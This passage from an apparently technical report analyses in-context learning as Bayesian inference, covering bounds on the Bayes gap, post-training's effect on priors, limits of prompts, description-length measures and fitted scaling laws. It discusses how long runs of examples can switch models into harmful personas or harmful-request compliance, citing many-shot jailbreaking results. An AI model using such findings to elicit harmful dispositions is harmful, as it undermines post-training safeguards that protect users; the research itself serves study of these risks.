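The Bayes gap is the average squared difference between the network's prediction and the exact Bayesian prediction computed from the pretraining distribution. The posterior variance is the uncertainty that remains because the examples don't fully determine the task. It is the same for every network, and only more examples can reduce it.

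For a simplified transformer that gives every example equal weight, Wakayama and Suzuki prove that the expected Bayes gap is at most of the order of

m^(−c) + m/(pM) + 1/M,

ignoring logarithmic factors. M is the number of pretraining prompts, p is the number of examples in each, m is the number of features the network computes, and c depends on the smoothness and dimension of the problem. More features allow a closer approximation but take more data to learn. The researchers then trained a GPT-2-type transformer on a mixture of linear and non-linear regression, for which they could calculate the exact Bayesian answer. The gap shrank as M and p grew. A formula of this form explained 91 per cent of the variation in the gap, compared with 3 per cent or less for formulas with only M or only p.

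One term in their bound on the posterior variance is proportional to the prior odds against the true type of task, multiplied by e^(−kd/2) after k examples, where d is the evidence per example in natural-log units. This product falls below 1 after about 2L/d examples, which is twice the switching point. In the experiment, which had only two types of task, about three examples were often enough to identify the right one.

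The Bayes gap is an average over prompts like those in pretraining, so a small gap can hide large errors on particular prompts. Gagnon, Elmoznino and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive*, measured where these errors occur. They trained transformers of four sizes on a family of about 12,000 hidden Markov models and compared each prediction with the exact Bayesian one. The predictions matched at the very start of a sequence, diverged most after a short stretch of text, when many of the 12,000 models were still possible, and then converged again. The maximum divergence was smaller in larger networks, but the peak appeared at every size. Training on more short sequences did not significantly improve the predictions.

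A likely cause is that such contexts are harder to fit. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) argues that prediction becomes intrinsically harder as probability spreads over more possible next tokens. Training may also neglect short contexts, because most positions in a long document come after a lot of text. When Elmoznino and colleagues trained networks to predict only the second half of each sequence, predictions with little context got worse. A forecast of 7 or 9 examples concerns this stage, while the evidence is still inconclusive, but it may involve only a few serious candidates instead of thousands, so the errors could be smaller.

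Next-token training may also fail to produce Bayesian predictions for rare dispositions. Fiction contains many ruthless characters, but pretraining data probably contains few transcripts in which an assistant gives fifty ruthless answers in a row. Li and Teng's bound implies that a model could predict badly after such an opening with almost no increase in its average loss. Wakayama and Suzuki also show that the Bayes gap can grow when the inputs in a prompt come from a different distribution than in pretraining. This growth is at most proportional to the distance between the two distributions of prompts.

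### What post-training does to the argument

Everything so far concerns pretraining, but users mostly talk to models that have also been post-trained. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token objective but changes the data. If the data contain only one answer to each prompt, the loss is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of 1. In practice, training stops before the model reaches this limit.

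Reinforcement learning changes the objective itself. A common version maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the known solution, in which the probability of an answer y to a prompt x is proportional to

P_base(y | x) exp(β r(x, y)).

P_base is the original model's probability, r is the reward, and a larger β means a weaker penalty. The reward thus shifts the log-odds between two answers by β times the difference in their rewards.

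A shift of this kind can cap the probability of a fitting answer, whereas a lower prior only delays the switch. Suppose that reinforcement learning divides the odds of every fitting answer in the worked example by 16, whatever the prompt. Without examples, the probability of a fitting answer falls from 0.30 to 0.026. With many examples, the original model approaches a probability of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. The post-trained model can approach only 0.36, or odds of 9 to 16, while a Bayesian with a lower prior would still get to 0.9. The cap matters less for a very consistent target. If the target gave the fitting answer 99.9 per cent of the time, the post-trained model could still reach 0.98.

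The formula also applies only to the kinds of prompts that occur in reinforcement learning. If those prompts never include a long series of ruthless examples, the objective doesn't determine how the model responds to one. We would have to measure whether the Bayesian behaviour from pretraining survives on such a prompt.

An exact Bayesian would be calibrated on data from its own training distribution, meaning that, for instance, 70 per cent of the answers it gave with 70 per cent confidence would be correct. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why pretraining should also produce calibration. If a model were 70 per cent confident on questions where it was right only 60 per cent of the time, a simple adjustment would lower its loss, and training should already have found it. This argument requires only that no easy improvement remains,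 not that the model predicts perfectly. In tests on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, pretrained models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, but instruction-tuning with reinforcement learning systematically broke the calibration. Calibration alone doesn't show that a model learns from examples as a Bayesian would.

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, tested learning from examples directly. They gave pretrained and post-trained models a series of examples, such as one person's answers to a survey, and measured the loss on each answer given the earlier ones. Post-trained Gemma and Qwen models had a higher loss than their pretrained versions in all 50 multiple-choice comparisons. For Llama, the loss was higher in 11 cases, unchanged in 11 and lower in 3. Across the three families, accuracy fell significantly in 35 of 76 comparisons and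 rose in 7. But on tests of general knowledge and ability, post-training raised accuracy more often than it lowered it.

Sorensen and colleagues suggest that post-training may create strong priors that examples can't easily override. The bound on a Bayesian's excess code length gives a rough check on this explanation. On individual answers to the World Values Survey, with up to 21 examples, Gemma's average loss rose from 1.50 before post-training to 4.10 after it. If these are natural-log units, the post-trained model needed about 79 more bits than the pretrained model to encode the whole series. A Bayesian could lose that much only if its prior for answering like the pretrained model were 2⁻⁷⁹ or less. Such a prior would be hard to distinguish from not learning from the examples at all. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same calculation gives only 6 bits, which an ordinary shift in the prior could explain.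 Arora and colleagues found their lower prior for harmful personas in this model, so their result may not hold for models that post-training has changed more.

Sorensen and colleagues largely reversed the damage. They fine-tuned the pretrained models with next-token loss on series of examples from many varied tasks. On new multiple-choice tasks, the resulting models had a lower loss than the pretrained ones in 14 of 15 comparisons. This supports the idea that training on many tasks with this objective produces the ability to learn from examples.

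Post-training may also reduce the evidence a model gets from each example. Dierking and colleagues fine-tuned models to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism, and then instructed them to answer from the other side. Models trained for longer complied less often. In most failures, they could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view. Further training on that recognition task alone restored much of the lost ability. A model that can't tell which answers fit a disposition would also get little evidence from examples of it, so d would fall and N* would rise. This is a conjecture, because the study used written descriptions instead of examples to steer the models, and its one-sided training was deliberately simpler than the post-training of a commercial assistant.

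## What a prompt can select and what it cannot teach

The formula N* = L/d gives a finite number of examples only if the target disposition has a prior above zero. Suppose the predictor in the worked example represents only its two dispositions, which give the fitting answer with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.9, and the prompt contains answers that fit 60 per cent of the time. Each fitting answer adds 1.58 bits in favour of the 0.9 disposition and each misfit removes 2.81, so the log-odds fall by an average of 0.17 bits per example. As the prompt grows, the predicted probability of a fitting answer approaches 0.3 instead of 0.6, and the predictor's average loss settles at 0.28 bits per answer more than if it had used 0.6. In general, a Bayesian's posterior concentrates on whichever represented disposition has the smallest KL divergence from the source of the examples.

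In an experiment, a missing disposition looks much like a very rare one, because both give a flat curve. But at 1.15 bits per example, 128 examples outweigh a description length of 147 bits, and a prior of 2⁻¹⁴⁷ is as good as zero. If a curve is still flat at that point, either the model doesn't represent the target or it gets very little evidence from the examples. (The same question arises for some sets of facts that failed to induce a persona, which a later section describes.)

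### When the right prompt exists

In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) worked out what a prompt can do to an ideal Bayesian predictor. Pretraining fixes which tasks the predictor represents and the prior probability of each, so a prompt can change only the posterior. They call a prompt optimal if it makes the predictor do as well on the target task as a predictor built for that task.

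An optimal prompt exists if the target is a single task with a prior above zero, since a long enough series of tokens will concentrate the posterior on it. A task that requires behaviour unlike anything in the pretraining mixture is out of reach. (A coin that lands heads exactly 20 per cent of the time doesn't count as new if pretraining covered all biases evenly, because the predictor can get as close to 20 per cent as one likes.)

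A prompt also cannot make a predictor behave ideally on some mixtures of familiar tasks. Suppose that each new sequence comes from one of two equally likely coins, one with a 20 per cent chance of heads and the other with 80 per cent. The ideal predictor starts with a 0.5 probability of heads, and after three heads it gives the next head a probability of 0.79. A predictor prompted with three heads and three tails also starts at 0.5, but because the prompt is evidence of a fair coin, three more heads raise the probability to only 0.64. Without a prompt, they would have raised it to 0.80.

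No other prompt solves the problem. If the prior over biases is uniform, the posterior after n tosses always has a single peak, and its variance is at most 1/(4n). The target has two peaks, which only a change of weights can produce.

Genewein and colleagues point out exceptions. If a model were pretrained on only two coins, one landing heads a third of the time and the other two thirds, a prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails would leave both coins equally probable. The worked example is similar, because near N* its posterior is split between target and default. So a prompt can leave a model split between two separate dispositions, although further evidence will soon favour one of them. If the disposition comes in degrees, a prompt with examples of both extremes will instead produce an intermediate degree of it.

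In principle, a predictor with a rich enough set of tasks would not have these limits. Genewein and colleagues consider Solomonoff's mixture, an uncomputable ideal that gives some prior probability to every computable way of generating data. A suitable prompt can bring it close to any computable target, but the prompt may have to be very long, and nobody knows whether a short one would do. They also construct a predictor that treats the prompt as a program and behaves as that program specifies. This helps explain how a prompt can give a language model a fact or rule that its training data never contained, though the model must already represent the more general task of applying what the prompt states. It is therefore hard to say what counts as a new task for a large model, as Genewein and colleagues acknowledge.

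### Coins, tokens and trained vectors

To test the theory, Genewein and colleagues pretrained a small LSTM and a one-layer transformer on sequences of 100 tosses, each from a coin with a random bias. They then adapted both networks to a single coin that lands heads 20 per cent of the time and to the two-coin mixture above. They tried all 64 possible prefixes of six real tosses. They also trained prefixes, using gradient descent to adjust the numbers that the network receives. The most flexible kind, soft prompting, replaces the network's internal representation of each prefix token with an arbitrary vector. For comparison, they fine-tuned the weights.

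For the single coin, six trained vectors made both networks optimal. They were tuned on sequences of 50 tosses but still worked well on sequences of 200. No prefix of six real tosses was as good. For the two-coin mixture, no prefix of any kind succeeded, and lengthening the trained prefixes to 25 didn't help. Fine-tuning all the weights worked for both networks, and LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weight matrices, worked for the transformer.

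Six tosses are weak evidence of a coin's bias. After one head in six, the exact Bayesian predictor gives the next head a probability of 0.25, and after none it gives 0.125. Either estimate changes with every new toss, whereas the ideal predictor would stay at 0.2. The networks' internal states varied mainly along two directions, which corresponded to the number of tosses and the share of heads. Trained vectors can produce states that six real tosses can't, so they may be able to put the network in a state like the one it would reach after many more tosses.

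Trained vectors can also do things that the Bayesian account doesn't cover. They made a transformer with random weights predict the two-coin mixture almost optimally for 50 tosses, after which its predictions quickly got worse, but they hardly affected an untrained LSTM. The limits of this method are still unclear. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that, for a single-layer transformer, there are datasets of only two examples that no trained prefix of any length can fit. Petrov and colleagues argued that a prefix can only add a bias to the output of an attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens. But *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found that trained prefixes changed the attention patterns of language models considerably and still performed badly, so the explanation for their limits is probably more complicated.

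Someone who can only type text is restricted to real tokens. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that such prompts can't make a transformer with fixed weights solve every task. Part of the reason is counting. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each prompt token can carry at most 16.6 bits. There are far fewer short prompts than long answers, so for some answers no short prompt will work. Other researchers have proved that prompts can make a transformer compute anything, but they used trained vectors or a specially constructed transformer. Yu and colleagues also show that finding the best prompt is NP-hard. No known method can do it efficiently in every case, so an optimal prompt may exist that nobody can find.

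### The best prompt need not look like the target

Typical examples of a disposition may not make the best prompt for it, although they are the natural choice. *Why Is Prompting Hard?* (Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2026) tested this on predictors pretrained on coin tosses, by searching all prompts of up to 15 tosses. In one case, pretraining contained two equally common coins, one landing heads 20 per cent of the time and the other 70 per cent, and the target was the 70 per cent coin. The best prompt was all heads, although the target coin would produce ten heads in a row only 3 per cent of the time. Each head adds log₂(0.7/0.2) = 1.81 bits of evidence for the target and each tail removes 1.42, so ten heads supply 18.1 bits, while a typical seven heads and three tails supply 8.4.

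If all biases are equally common in pretraining, ten heads are a poor prompt, because the predictor then assigns heads a probability of 92 per cent. Under this condition, the best prompts had about 70 per cent heads when both the prompt and the sequence to be predicted were long enough. The best prompt therefore depends on the pretraining distribution, which is usually unknown for a language model.

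Every answer in Bigelow and colleagues' prompts fits the persona, so the prompts resemble the ten heads. They are efficient if the model represents the persona as one fixed way of answering, but they overshoot if it represents the persona as a matter of degree.

For a target coin with 60 per cent heads, which was not in pretraining, the best prompt changed in length and composition without an obvious pattern as the sequences to be predicted got longer, before settling on all heads. That prompt selects the 70 per cent coin, the closest one in pretraining.

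Expert demonstrations had a similar weakness. Wenliang and colleagues trained predictors on the choices of simulated gamblers, who repeatedly picked one of two slot machines with unknown chances of a reward. The gamblers' skill ranged from random choice to an expert strategy. Each training sequence began with eight choices by one gambler and continued with 300 choices by the same gambler on new machines. Prompting with eight expert choices did not produce the best play. The best prompts explored little and mostly stayed with the more rewarding machine. They matched the return of expert demonstrations four times as long, probably because random gamblers also explore, which makes exploration weak evidence of skill.

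The best prompts were also hard to identify. Even an exhaustive search on 10,000 sample sequences often picked the wrong prompt for the 70 per cent coin, because many prompts were almost equally good. Wenliang and colleagues then tried prompts written by Gemini 2.5 Pro on versions of GPT-2 and Gemma-3 that they had fine-tuned on film reviews. The prompt that best predicted positive or negative reviews didn't always express the same sentiment. It took about 1,700 reviews to identify the best prompt half the time.

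### Measuring what fine-tuning adds

If a prompt can only select from what a model represents, we need a way to tell whether a disposition or ability is already there, which a test before fine-tuning may not show. Donoway and colleagues' answer is to measure how much information fine-tuning has to add. Their excess description length (EDL) is the prequential code length of the training answers minus n times the final test loss:

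EDL = Σ −log₂ q_{i−1}(y_i | x_i) − n L_test.

Here q_{i−1} is the model after training on the first i − 1 of n examples, and L_test is the average code length of a new answer under the final model. The difference is the information the model has absorbed from the training answers and can use on new ones.

Suppose two models learn to answer yes/no questions, and the loss of each falls from 1 bit per answer to 0.2. If the first model's loss falls steadily over the first 50 examples and then stays level, its EDL is half of 50 × 0.8, or 20 bits. If the second's falls just as steadily over 5,000 examples, its EDL is 2,000 bits. Tests before and after training would show no difference between them.

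Donoway and colleagues use toy models to explain how the measure behaves:

- **Random labels.** If each answer is one of four labels chosen at random, 1,000 answers take 2,000 bits to encode. The final model still needs 2 bits for each new answer, so the EDL is zero, even if the model has memorised all 1,000. It can be negative if memorising makes the model overconfident about new questions.
- **One telling example.** Suppose that a learner considers 1,024 equally probable rules, which is 10 bits of uncertainty. If each rule gives a different answer to a certain question, a single example identifies the right one and removes all 10 bits.
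- **Rare cases.** A rule that saves 1 bit per answer but applies to only one question in 100 improves the average by 0.01 bits. A disposition that shows only on rare questions can therefore change completely while the EDL hardly moves.
- **Separate parts.** If a task has 50 parts and each example shows one at random, it takes about 225 examples on average to see them all. Until then, additional examples can become more valuable, because the model needs every part before it can generalise. Afterwards they are mostly redundant.
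- **Format.** A model may quickly learn to begin with "The answer is" long before it learns to answer correctly. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend measuring only the tokens of the answer itself.

Donoway and colleagues limit the information from one example to the logarithm of the number of possible answers, or 1 bit for a yes/no question. That limit holds on average, but a single answer can exceed it. If only one of the 1,024 rules implies Yes, and the answer is Yes, the learner had given that answer a probability of 1/1,024, so it takes 10 bits to encode and removes 10 bits of uncertainty. But averaged over all the rules, the question supplies only 0.011 bits. An open-ended answer can therefore identify a disposition much more reliably than a Yes or No.

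### Eliciting and teaching

According to Donoway and colleagues, eliciting an existing ability produces a large improvement with few bits, and the EDL per example falls from the start as the dataset grows. Teaching a new ability takes many more bits, and the EDL per example can rise at first while the model learns the parts of that ability.

The researchers preview an experiment that supports this interpretation. They first taught models a skill, such as multiplication in a particular notation, and then fine-tuned them on a task that required it. The task then showed the pattern of eliciting, and the information needed fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Because the researchers added the missing knowledge themselves, this is better evidence than a comparison between easy and hard tasks.

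*Bits That Count* tested the measure across several model families and kinds of task. When a model already had an ability, a few bits in a single training example often unlocked a large share of its maximum performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the performance gap. The distinction between teaching an ability and eliciting it matters for safety because people with few resources can get a dangerous ability from a model if it only needs eliciting.

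Prompts and fine-tuning can also be compared directly by measuring both in bits. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) defines the complexity of a task for a given model as the length of the shortest program that reaches a certain score with access to the model's weights. The program may contain a compressed prompt, compressed training data or trained weights. As with Kolmogorov complexity, experiments can only give upper bounds on this length.

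On grade-school mathematics problems, none of the three pretrained models tested scored above 29.6 per cent at first. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the score of Olmo3 32B to 72.2 per cent. Across the tests, prompts worked best when the program had to be very short, but their gains were modest. Training on a small dataset took more bits and produced larger gains, and the longest programs contained trained weights.

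The pretrained Olmo3 7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score in mathematics, but after post-training, anything beyond 10,000 bits made little difference. This may be partly because the post-training data included the benchmark's training problems. Even so, the result suggests that after post-training, a prompt can bring out an ability that previously required a long fine-tuning run.

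### What carries over to prompts

Donoway and colleagues developed EDL for supervised fine-tuning, where each example changes the weights. The definition also makes sense for a prompt. One can encode each answer using the answers before it, then subtract N times the average code length of a new answer at the end of the prompt. For an ideal Bayesian, the result has a simple meaning. Bayes' rule implies

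log₂ [P(x | T) / P(x)] = L − log₂ [1 / P(T | x)].

The left side is the predictor's total code length minus the target disposition's, in bits. As the posterior approaches 1, the last term approaches 0 and the difference approaches L, or about 10 bits in the worked example. The area under a learning curve could therefore measure a disposition's description length without a separate estimate of d. If the disposition comes in degrees, the area also includes the (k/2) log₂ N bits for learning the degree.

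The toy models of random labels and of one telling example also carry over, because they depend only on probabilities. The two patterns that distinguish eliciting from teaching don't carry over as easily. In the worked example, the predictor's answers have hardly changed after three examples, so the EDL is close to zero. After 30 examples it is close to 10 bits, or a third of a bit per example, and from then on the EDL per example falls. The initial rise looks like teaching, but the target disposition was there from the start and was only rare. A rise like this in a prompt is therefore not evidence that the model has learned something new.

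It is also still a conjecture that a prompt can elicit a disposition if fine-tuning can elicit it with few bits. Genewein and colleagues' single-coin result gives reason to doubt it. Both networks could already predict the coin perfectly, and six trained vectors were enough to make them do so, but no sequence of six real tosses was. Testing the conjecture in a language model would require measuring both the EDL of fine-tuning and the switching point in the prompt for the same set of dispositions, then checking whether the two rise together.

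## The Bayesian scaling law and its rivals

Estimating a disposition's prior or its switching point from measured answers requires a formula for the whole curve. Arora and colleagues derived one from Bayes' rule and call it a Bayesian scaling law. A scaling law relates a model's performance to the amount of some resource, here the number of examples in the prompt.

### A curve with four parameters

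The law covers any number of dispositions. With only a target and a default, it has four parameters:

- ρ is the target's prior.
- P₊ is the probability of a fitting answer under the target.
- P₋ is the probability of the same answer under the default.
- K is the efficiency coefficient, which scales how much each example counts.

Suppose that every example in the prompt has a fitting answer. Each one multiplies the target's weight by P₊ and the default's by P₋, so after n examples the weights are ρP₊ⁿ and (1 − ρ)P₋ⁿ. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the two posteriors. The probability of one more fitting answer is the average of P₊ and P₋, weighted by these posteriors. Replacing n examples with Kn effective ones gives the law:

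P(fitting answer | n) = [ρ P₊^(Kn+1) + (1 − ρ) P₋^(Kn+1)] / [ρ P₊^(Kn) + (1 − ρ) P₋^(Kn)].

The evidence per example is therefore d = K log₂(P₊/P₋) bits, and the switching point of a rare target is still L/d.

With the values from the worked example (ρ = 0.001, P₊ = 0.9, P₋ = 0.3) and K = 1, the curve starts at 0.30 and is only at 0.32 after three examples. It climbs to 0.42 after five, 0.55 after six and 0.71 after seven, and levels off just below 0.9 from about the tenth example. With K = 0.1, the curve has the same shape but takes ten times as many examples, so it reaches 0.42 after 50 and 0.89 after 100.

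Arora and colleagues use K to adjust for the length and informativeness of the examples. But for an exact Bayesian, the ratio P₊/P₋ already measures how informative an answer is, so K should be 1 if the examples are independent given the disposition. In their fits to Llama 3.1 8B on six datasets, before and after post-training, K was between 0.015 and 0.40 in all but one case. It was 0.064 for the psychopathy persona in the post-trained model. With that value, reaching the target in the worked example would take about 99 examples instead of 7.

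A low K could mean that the model underuses the evidence, or that the examples partly repeat each other, in which case even an exact Bayesian would discount them. K also applies equally to every example, so the law can't represent evidence that grows sub-linearly with the number of examples, which the formula of Bigelow and colleagues can.

### The assumption of identical examples

The law is exact only if all examples have the same probability under a given disposition. To cover random examples, the proof averages the numerator and denominator separately, then divides. The average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages, so this step fails when examples vary.

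Prompts that contain only fitting Yes/No answers come fairly close to the assumption, although some statements provide more evidence than others. In the worked example, the error is still small when answers are sampled from the target. The average probability of a sampled answer is 0.82 under the target and 0.34 under the default, which gives 1.27 bits per example instead of the correct KL divergence of 1.15 bits. The law would put the switch at 8 examples instead of 9.

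The error can be much larger if a few answers carry most of the evidence. Suppose the target gives a tell-tale answer one time in 10, the default gives it one time in 10,000, and both otherwise give the same ordinary answer. A tell-tale answer adds 10 bits of evidence for the target and an ordinary one removes 0.15, so answers sampled from the target add 0.86 bits on average. A Bayesian with a prior of 1 in 1,000 on the target would switch to it after about 12 examples. But the average probability of a sampled answer is 0.82 under the target and 0.90 under the default. With these averages, the law would predict that the target becomes less probable with every example, and so that the switch never happens.

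Arora and colleagues fit P₊, P₋ and K to the measured curve instead of calculating them, so the formula can still match a curve that breaks the assumption. The fitted values may then not be the probabilities they are supposed to represent.

### Laws without a prior

The rival laws describe the curve without hypotheses or priors. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) found that learning from examples often follows a power law in the number of examples, and that fine-tuning raised the number needed but left the scaling law the same. Arora and colleagues compared their Bayesian law with this power law, a bounded version of it and a logistic curve. All three rivals describe the code length of the next answer, which falls towards a final level E.

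| Law | Code length after n examples | Parameters for M dispositions |
|---|---|---|
| Power | C n^(−α) + E | 3M |
| Bounded power | C (1 + n/n₀)^(−α) + E | 4M |
| Logistic | C / (1 + (n/n₀)^α) + E | 4M |
| Bayesian | minus the logarithm of the formula above | M² + M + 1, or 3M + 1 |

Under a power law, every doubling of the number of examples reduces the excess over E by the same factor. Researchers still use it widely. *Video models are in-context learners* (2026) fits a power law without a final level to the errors of video models, and in one case the error fell by 5.9 per cent per doubling. At that rate, halving the error would take more than 11 doublings. A power law is infinite at n = 0, so the fit has to leave out the case without examples, which defines a default disposition. The bounded power law and the logistic curve both start at the finite value C + E.

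The Bayesian law differs from the others mainly when there are many examples. In the worked case, once the target's posterior is much larger than the default's, each additional example divides the default's posterior by 3. This decline is exponential, so it is eventually faster than any power law. Over a limited range of examples, though, all these formulas can produce similar curves.

The full Bayesian law has many parameters because it needs the probability of each disposition's answers under every other disposition. It has 31 parameters for the five concepts of GINC, the artificial dataset from Xie and colleagues. The shorter versions have 16 because they set many of these probabilities equal. With two dispositions, there are no probabilities to set equal, so the full and shorter versions each have seven parameters.

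### How well the laws fit

Arora and colleagues first tested the laws on transformers they had trained on GINC. They measured error as the root-mean-square difference between the fitted and observed probabilities, divided by the average observed probability. When they fitted each law to the whole curve, the average errors were between 0.028 and 0.029, so these fits hardly distinguish the laws. They then fitted only the start of each curve and measured the error on the rest. The table gives average errors over five network sizes, using a 16-parameter version of the Bayesian law.

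| Part of the curve used for fitting | Bayesian | Power | Bounded power | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 5% | 0.049 | 0.062 | 0.114 | 0.081 |
| First 10% | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.057 | 0.061 |
| First 20% | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.036 | 0.035 |
| First 50% | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 |

The Bayesian law predicts clearly better than its rivals only when it is fitted to very little data. The paper's summary also gives it a lower error when the laws are fitted to the first 10 per cent of each curve (0.047 against 0.066 for the power law), but the paper's results by network size don't show this. Its advantage with little data may come partly from having fewer parameters. On five concepts, the Bayesian and power laws have 16 and 15 parameters, and at 5 per cent they did better than the other two laws, which have 20. The 31-parameter version of the Bayesian law fitted whole curves as well as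 any rival, but its error was 0.156 when it was used to extrapolate from the first 10 per cent.

The researchers then tested the laws on seven post-trained Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The six datasets were a true/false test of common sense, a multiple-choice reasoning test, three personas and a set of harmful requests. For each model and dataset they used 50 prompts that filled the context window, and they discarded the last tenth of each because many models deteriorated there. The average errors were 0.160 for the logistic law, 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.164 for the bounded power law and 0.168 for the power law. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, but the logistic law's error was significantly lower than the Bayesian law's.

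These averages mostly reflect the harmful requests, where every law fitted badly, with errors of 0.62 to 0.66. The personas are closer to this report's subject, and all the laws fitted them much better. Averaged over the seven models and three personas, the error is 0.050 for the bounded and logistic laws and 0.054 for the Bayesian and power laws. For Llama 3.1 405B, the Bayesian law's error was between 0.008 and 0.015. Persona curves can therefore be described accurately by laws with or without a basis in Bayes' rule. All the fits to real models used the whole curve, so they don't test whether the Bayesian law can predict a curve.

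### The same curve from different mechanisms

Arora and colleagues consider their results compatible with a Bayesian interpretation, but because other laws fit equally well, they do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners. They add that current models may be unable to do Bayesian inference over everything in a web-sized corpus, but could still behave approximately like Bayesians.

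There is good reason to expect such ties, because several mechanisms produce learning curves of the same shape, as Novikov (2026) shows in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*. In one of his models, the learner has no hypotheses or prior and only remembers which situations it has already met. Its error falls exponentially if all situations are equally common. If their frequencies follow a power law, so does the error, because rare situations keep turning up for a long time. Novikov concludes that a learning curve reveals more about the learner's environment than about its internal structure. His model leaves out generalisation, so it isn't a realistic account of a language model, but it shows that a curve of this shape doesn't require Bayesian inference.

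Averaging over prompts can also change the curve's shape. If the excess loss falls exponentially on every prompt, at rates that follow a gamma distribution across prompts, the average is C(1 + n/n₀)^(−α), which is exactly the bounded power law. Bayesian curves can therefore average to a power law. With an average rate of 0.1 per example and a shape parameter of 1, the averaged excess after 100 examples is still 9 per cent of its initial value, whereas a single exponential with that rate would have fallen to less than 0.005 per cent. According to *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), psychologists have long debated whether individual learning is exponential and only the averages look like power laws.

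*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found this effect in language models that attempt a problem many times. On each problem, the probability of failing every attempt falls exponentially with the number of attempts. But across a set of problems, the negative logarithm of the average success rate follows a power law, because a few problems are extremely hard. Using the distribution of difficulty, the researchers could forecast the exponent with an error about ten times smaller than before. The equivalent for examples in a prompt would be to fit each prompt separately, or at least to measure how much prompts vary, because an average over 50 prompts hides whether the model's behaviour switches suddenly on each one.

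A power law isn't evidence against Bayes' rule either. When a Bayesian has to learn the degree of a disposition, the excess loss shrinks roughly as 1/n, which is a power law with exponent 1.

### What post-training changed

If the theory's interpretation of the fitted parameters is correct, they can show whether post-training lowers ρ, which only delays the switch, or P₊, which limits how high the curve can rise.

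Arora and colleagues tested this on their GINC models by treating one concept as favoured and the other four as disfavoured. Small amounts of supervised fine-tuning strongly changed the fitted priors but hardly changed the fitted probabilities within each concept. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before examples in the prompt stopped bringing back the disfavoured concepts. Fine-tuning also seemed more superficial in larger models when all models had the same number of training steps, but this was mainly because the small ones were undertrained. The fits became less reliable with more fine-tuning. A hundredfold increase raised the Bayesian law's average error from 0.034 to 0.111 and its rivals' errors to the same level.

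The researchers also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to raise the probability of a preferred text relative to a rejected one. The preferred text came from the favoured concept and the rejected one from another. DPO changed the probabilities within all the concepts and lowered them for the favoured one. This is a known side effect, probably because DPO rewards only the difference between the two texts' probabilities. All the laws fitted worse as DPO continued, with average errors of 0.22 or more. So the finding that post-training mostly changes the prior holds for light supervised fine-tuning on artificial data, but not for post-training in general.

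Arora and colleagues found that post-training lowered the prior for unwanted behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B. This did not prevent the model from switching to that behaviour, because the fitted posterior still approached its maximum after enough examples. They conclude that post-training changes only the prior, not the model's knowledge of the behaviour, possibly because it uses much less computation than pretraining.

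The paper's fitted parameters suggest a more complicated explanation. For the three personas and their opposites, the fitted probability of a matching answer under the right disposition was 0.53 to 0.63 in the pretrained model and 0.98 to 1.00 in the post-trained one. Even after a complete switch, the pretrained model would answer in character only a little more often than chance, while the post-trained model would almost always do so. The pretrained model deteriorated in long prompts, which may have lowered its values. On the harmful requests, the corresponding probability fell from 0.85 in the pretrained model to 0.39 in the post-trained one. This drop resembles the cap that reward-based training can produce, and a lower prior alone can't explain it.

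Post-training may also have increased the evidence per example, although K fell for all three personas. Because the answers are Yes or No, P₋ for a persona is roughly 1 minus the matching probability of its opposite. For narcissism, this gives about 0.05 bits per example in the pretrained model and 0.15 to 0.20 in the post-trained one. A description length of 10 bits would then take roughly 200 examples before post-training and 50 to 66 after it. The estimate is crude because the fit did not force these probabilities to sum to 1, but it agrees with Wolf and colleagues' conjecture that post-training can make a bad disposition easier to recognise as well as less probable.

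### Extrapolating and forecasting

Arora and colleagues obtain the prior by fitting the curve. Someone who has measured the curve for the first few examples can use their law to extrapolate the rest, which helps them decide whether to test a longer prompt. A forecast from description length would have to supply L before anyone had measured the curve.

Even extrapolation has a basic limit. While the target is still improbable, the increase in the probability of a fitting answer is approximately

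ρ (P₊ − P₋) (P₊/P₋)^(Kn).

The start of the curve therefore determines the product ρ(P₊ − P₋) and the rate of growth, but not ρ, P₊ and K separately. In the worked example, the probability of a fitting answer after three examples is 0.316. A second model with ρ = 0.002, P₊ = 0.6 and K = 1.58 would give 0.315. We could not tell these two models apart with any realistic measurement of the first three examples, yet after ten examples the first is at 0.89 and the second at 0.60. The fits on GINC avoid part of this problem because they share K and the priors across five concepts.

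A few studies fix a concept's complexity in advance. In *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024) invented numerical concepts such as "between 5 and 10" and defined their complexity as the number of operators in the shortest formula. They gave four Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models 20 examples of a concept, half of them positive, and asked about a new case. As complexity rose from 1 to 5 operators, average accuracy fell from 83 to 66 per cent for Gemma 2 9B and from 90 to 74 per cent for Qwen2 72B. Across the five levels, the correlation between complexity and accuracy was between −0.85 and −0.96. This supports the idea that concepts with longer descriptions are harder to learn from a prompt. But the number of examples was always 20, so we can't tell from this how many more a complex concept needs, and an operator count is not a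 prior in bits.

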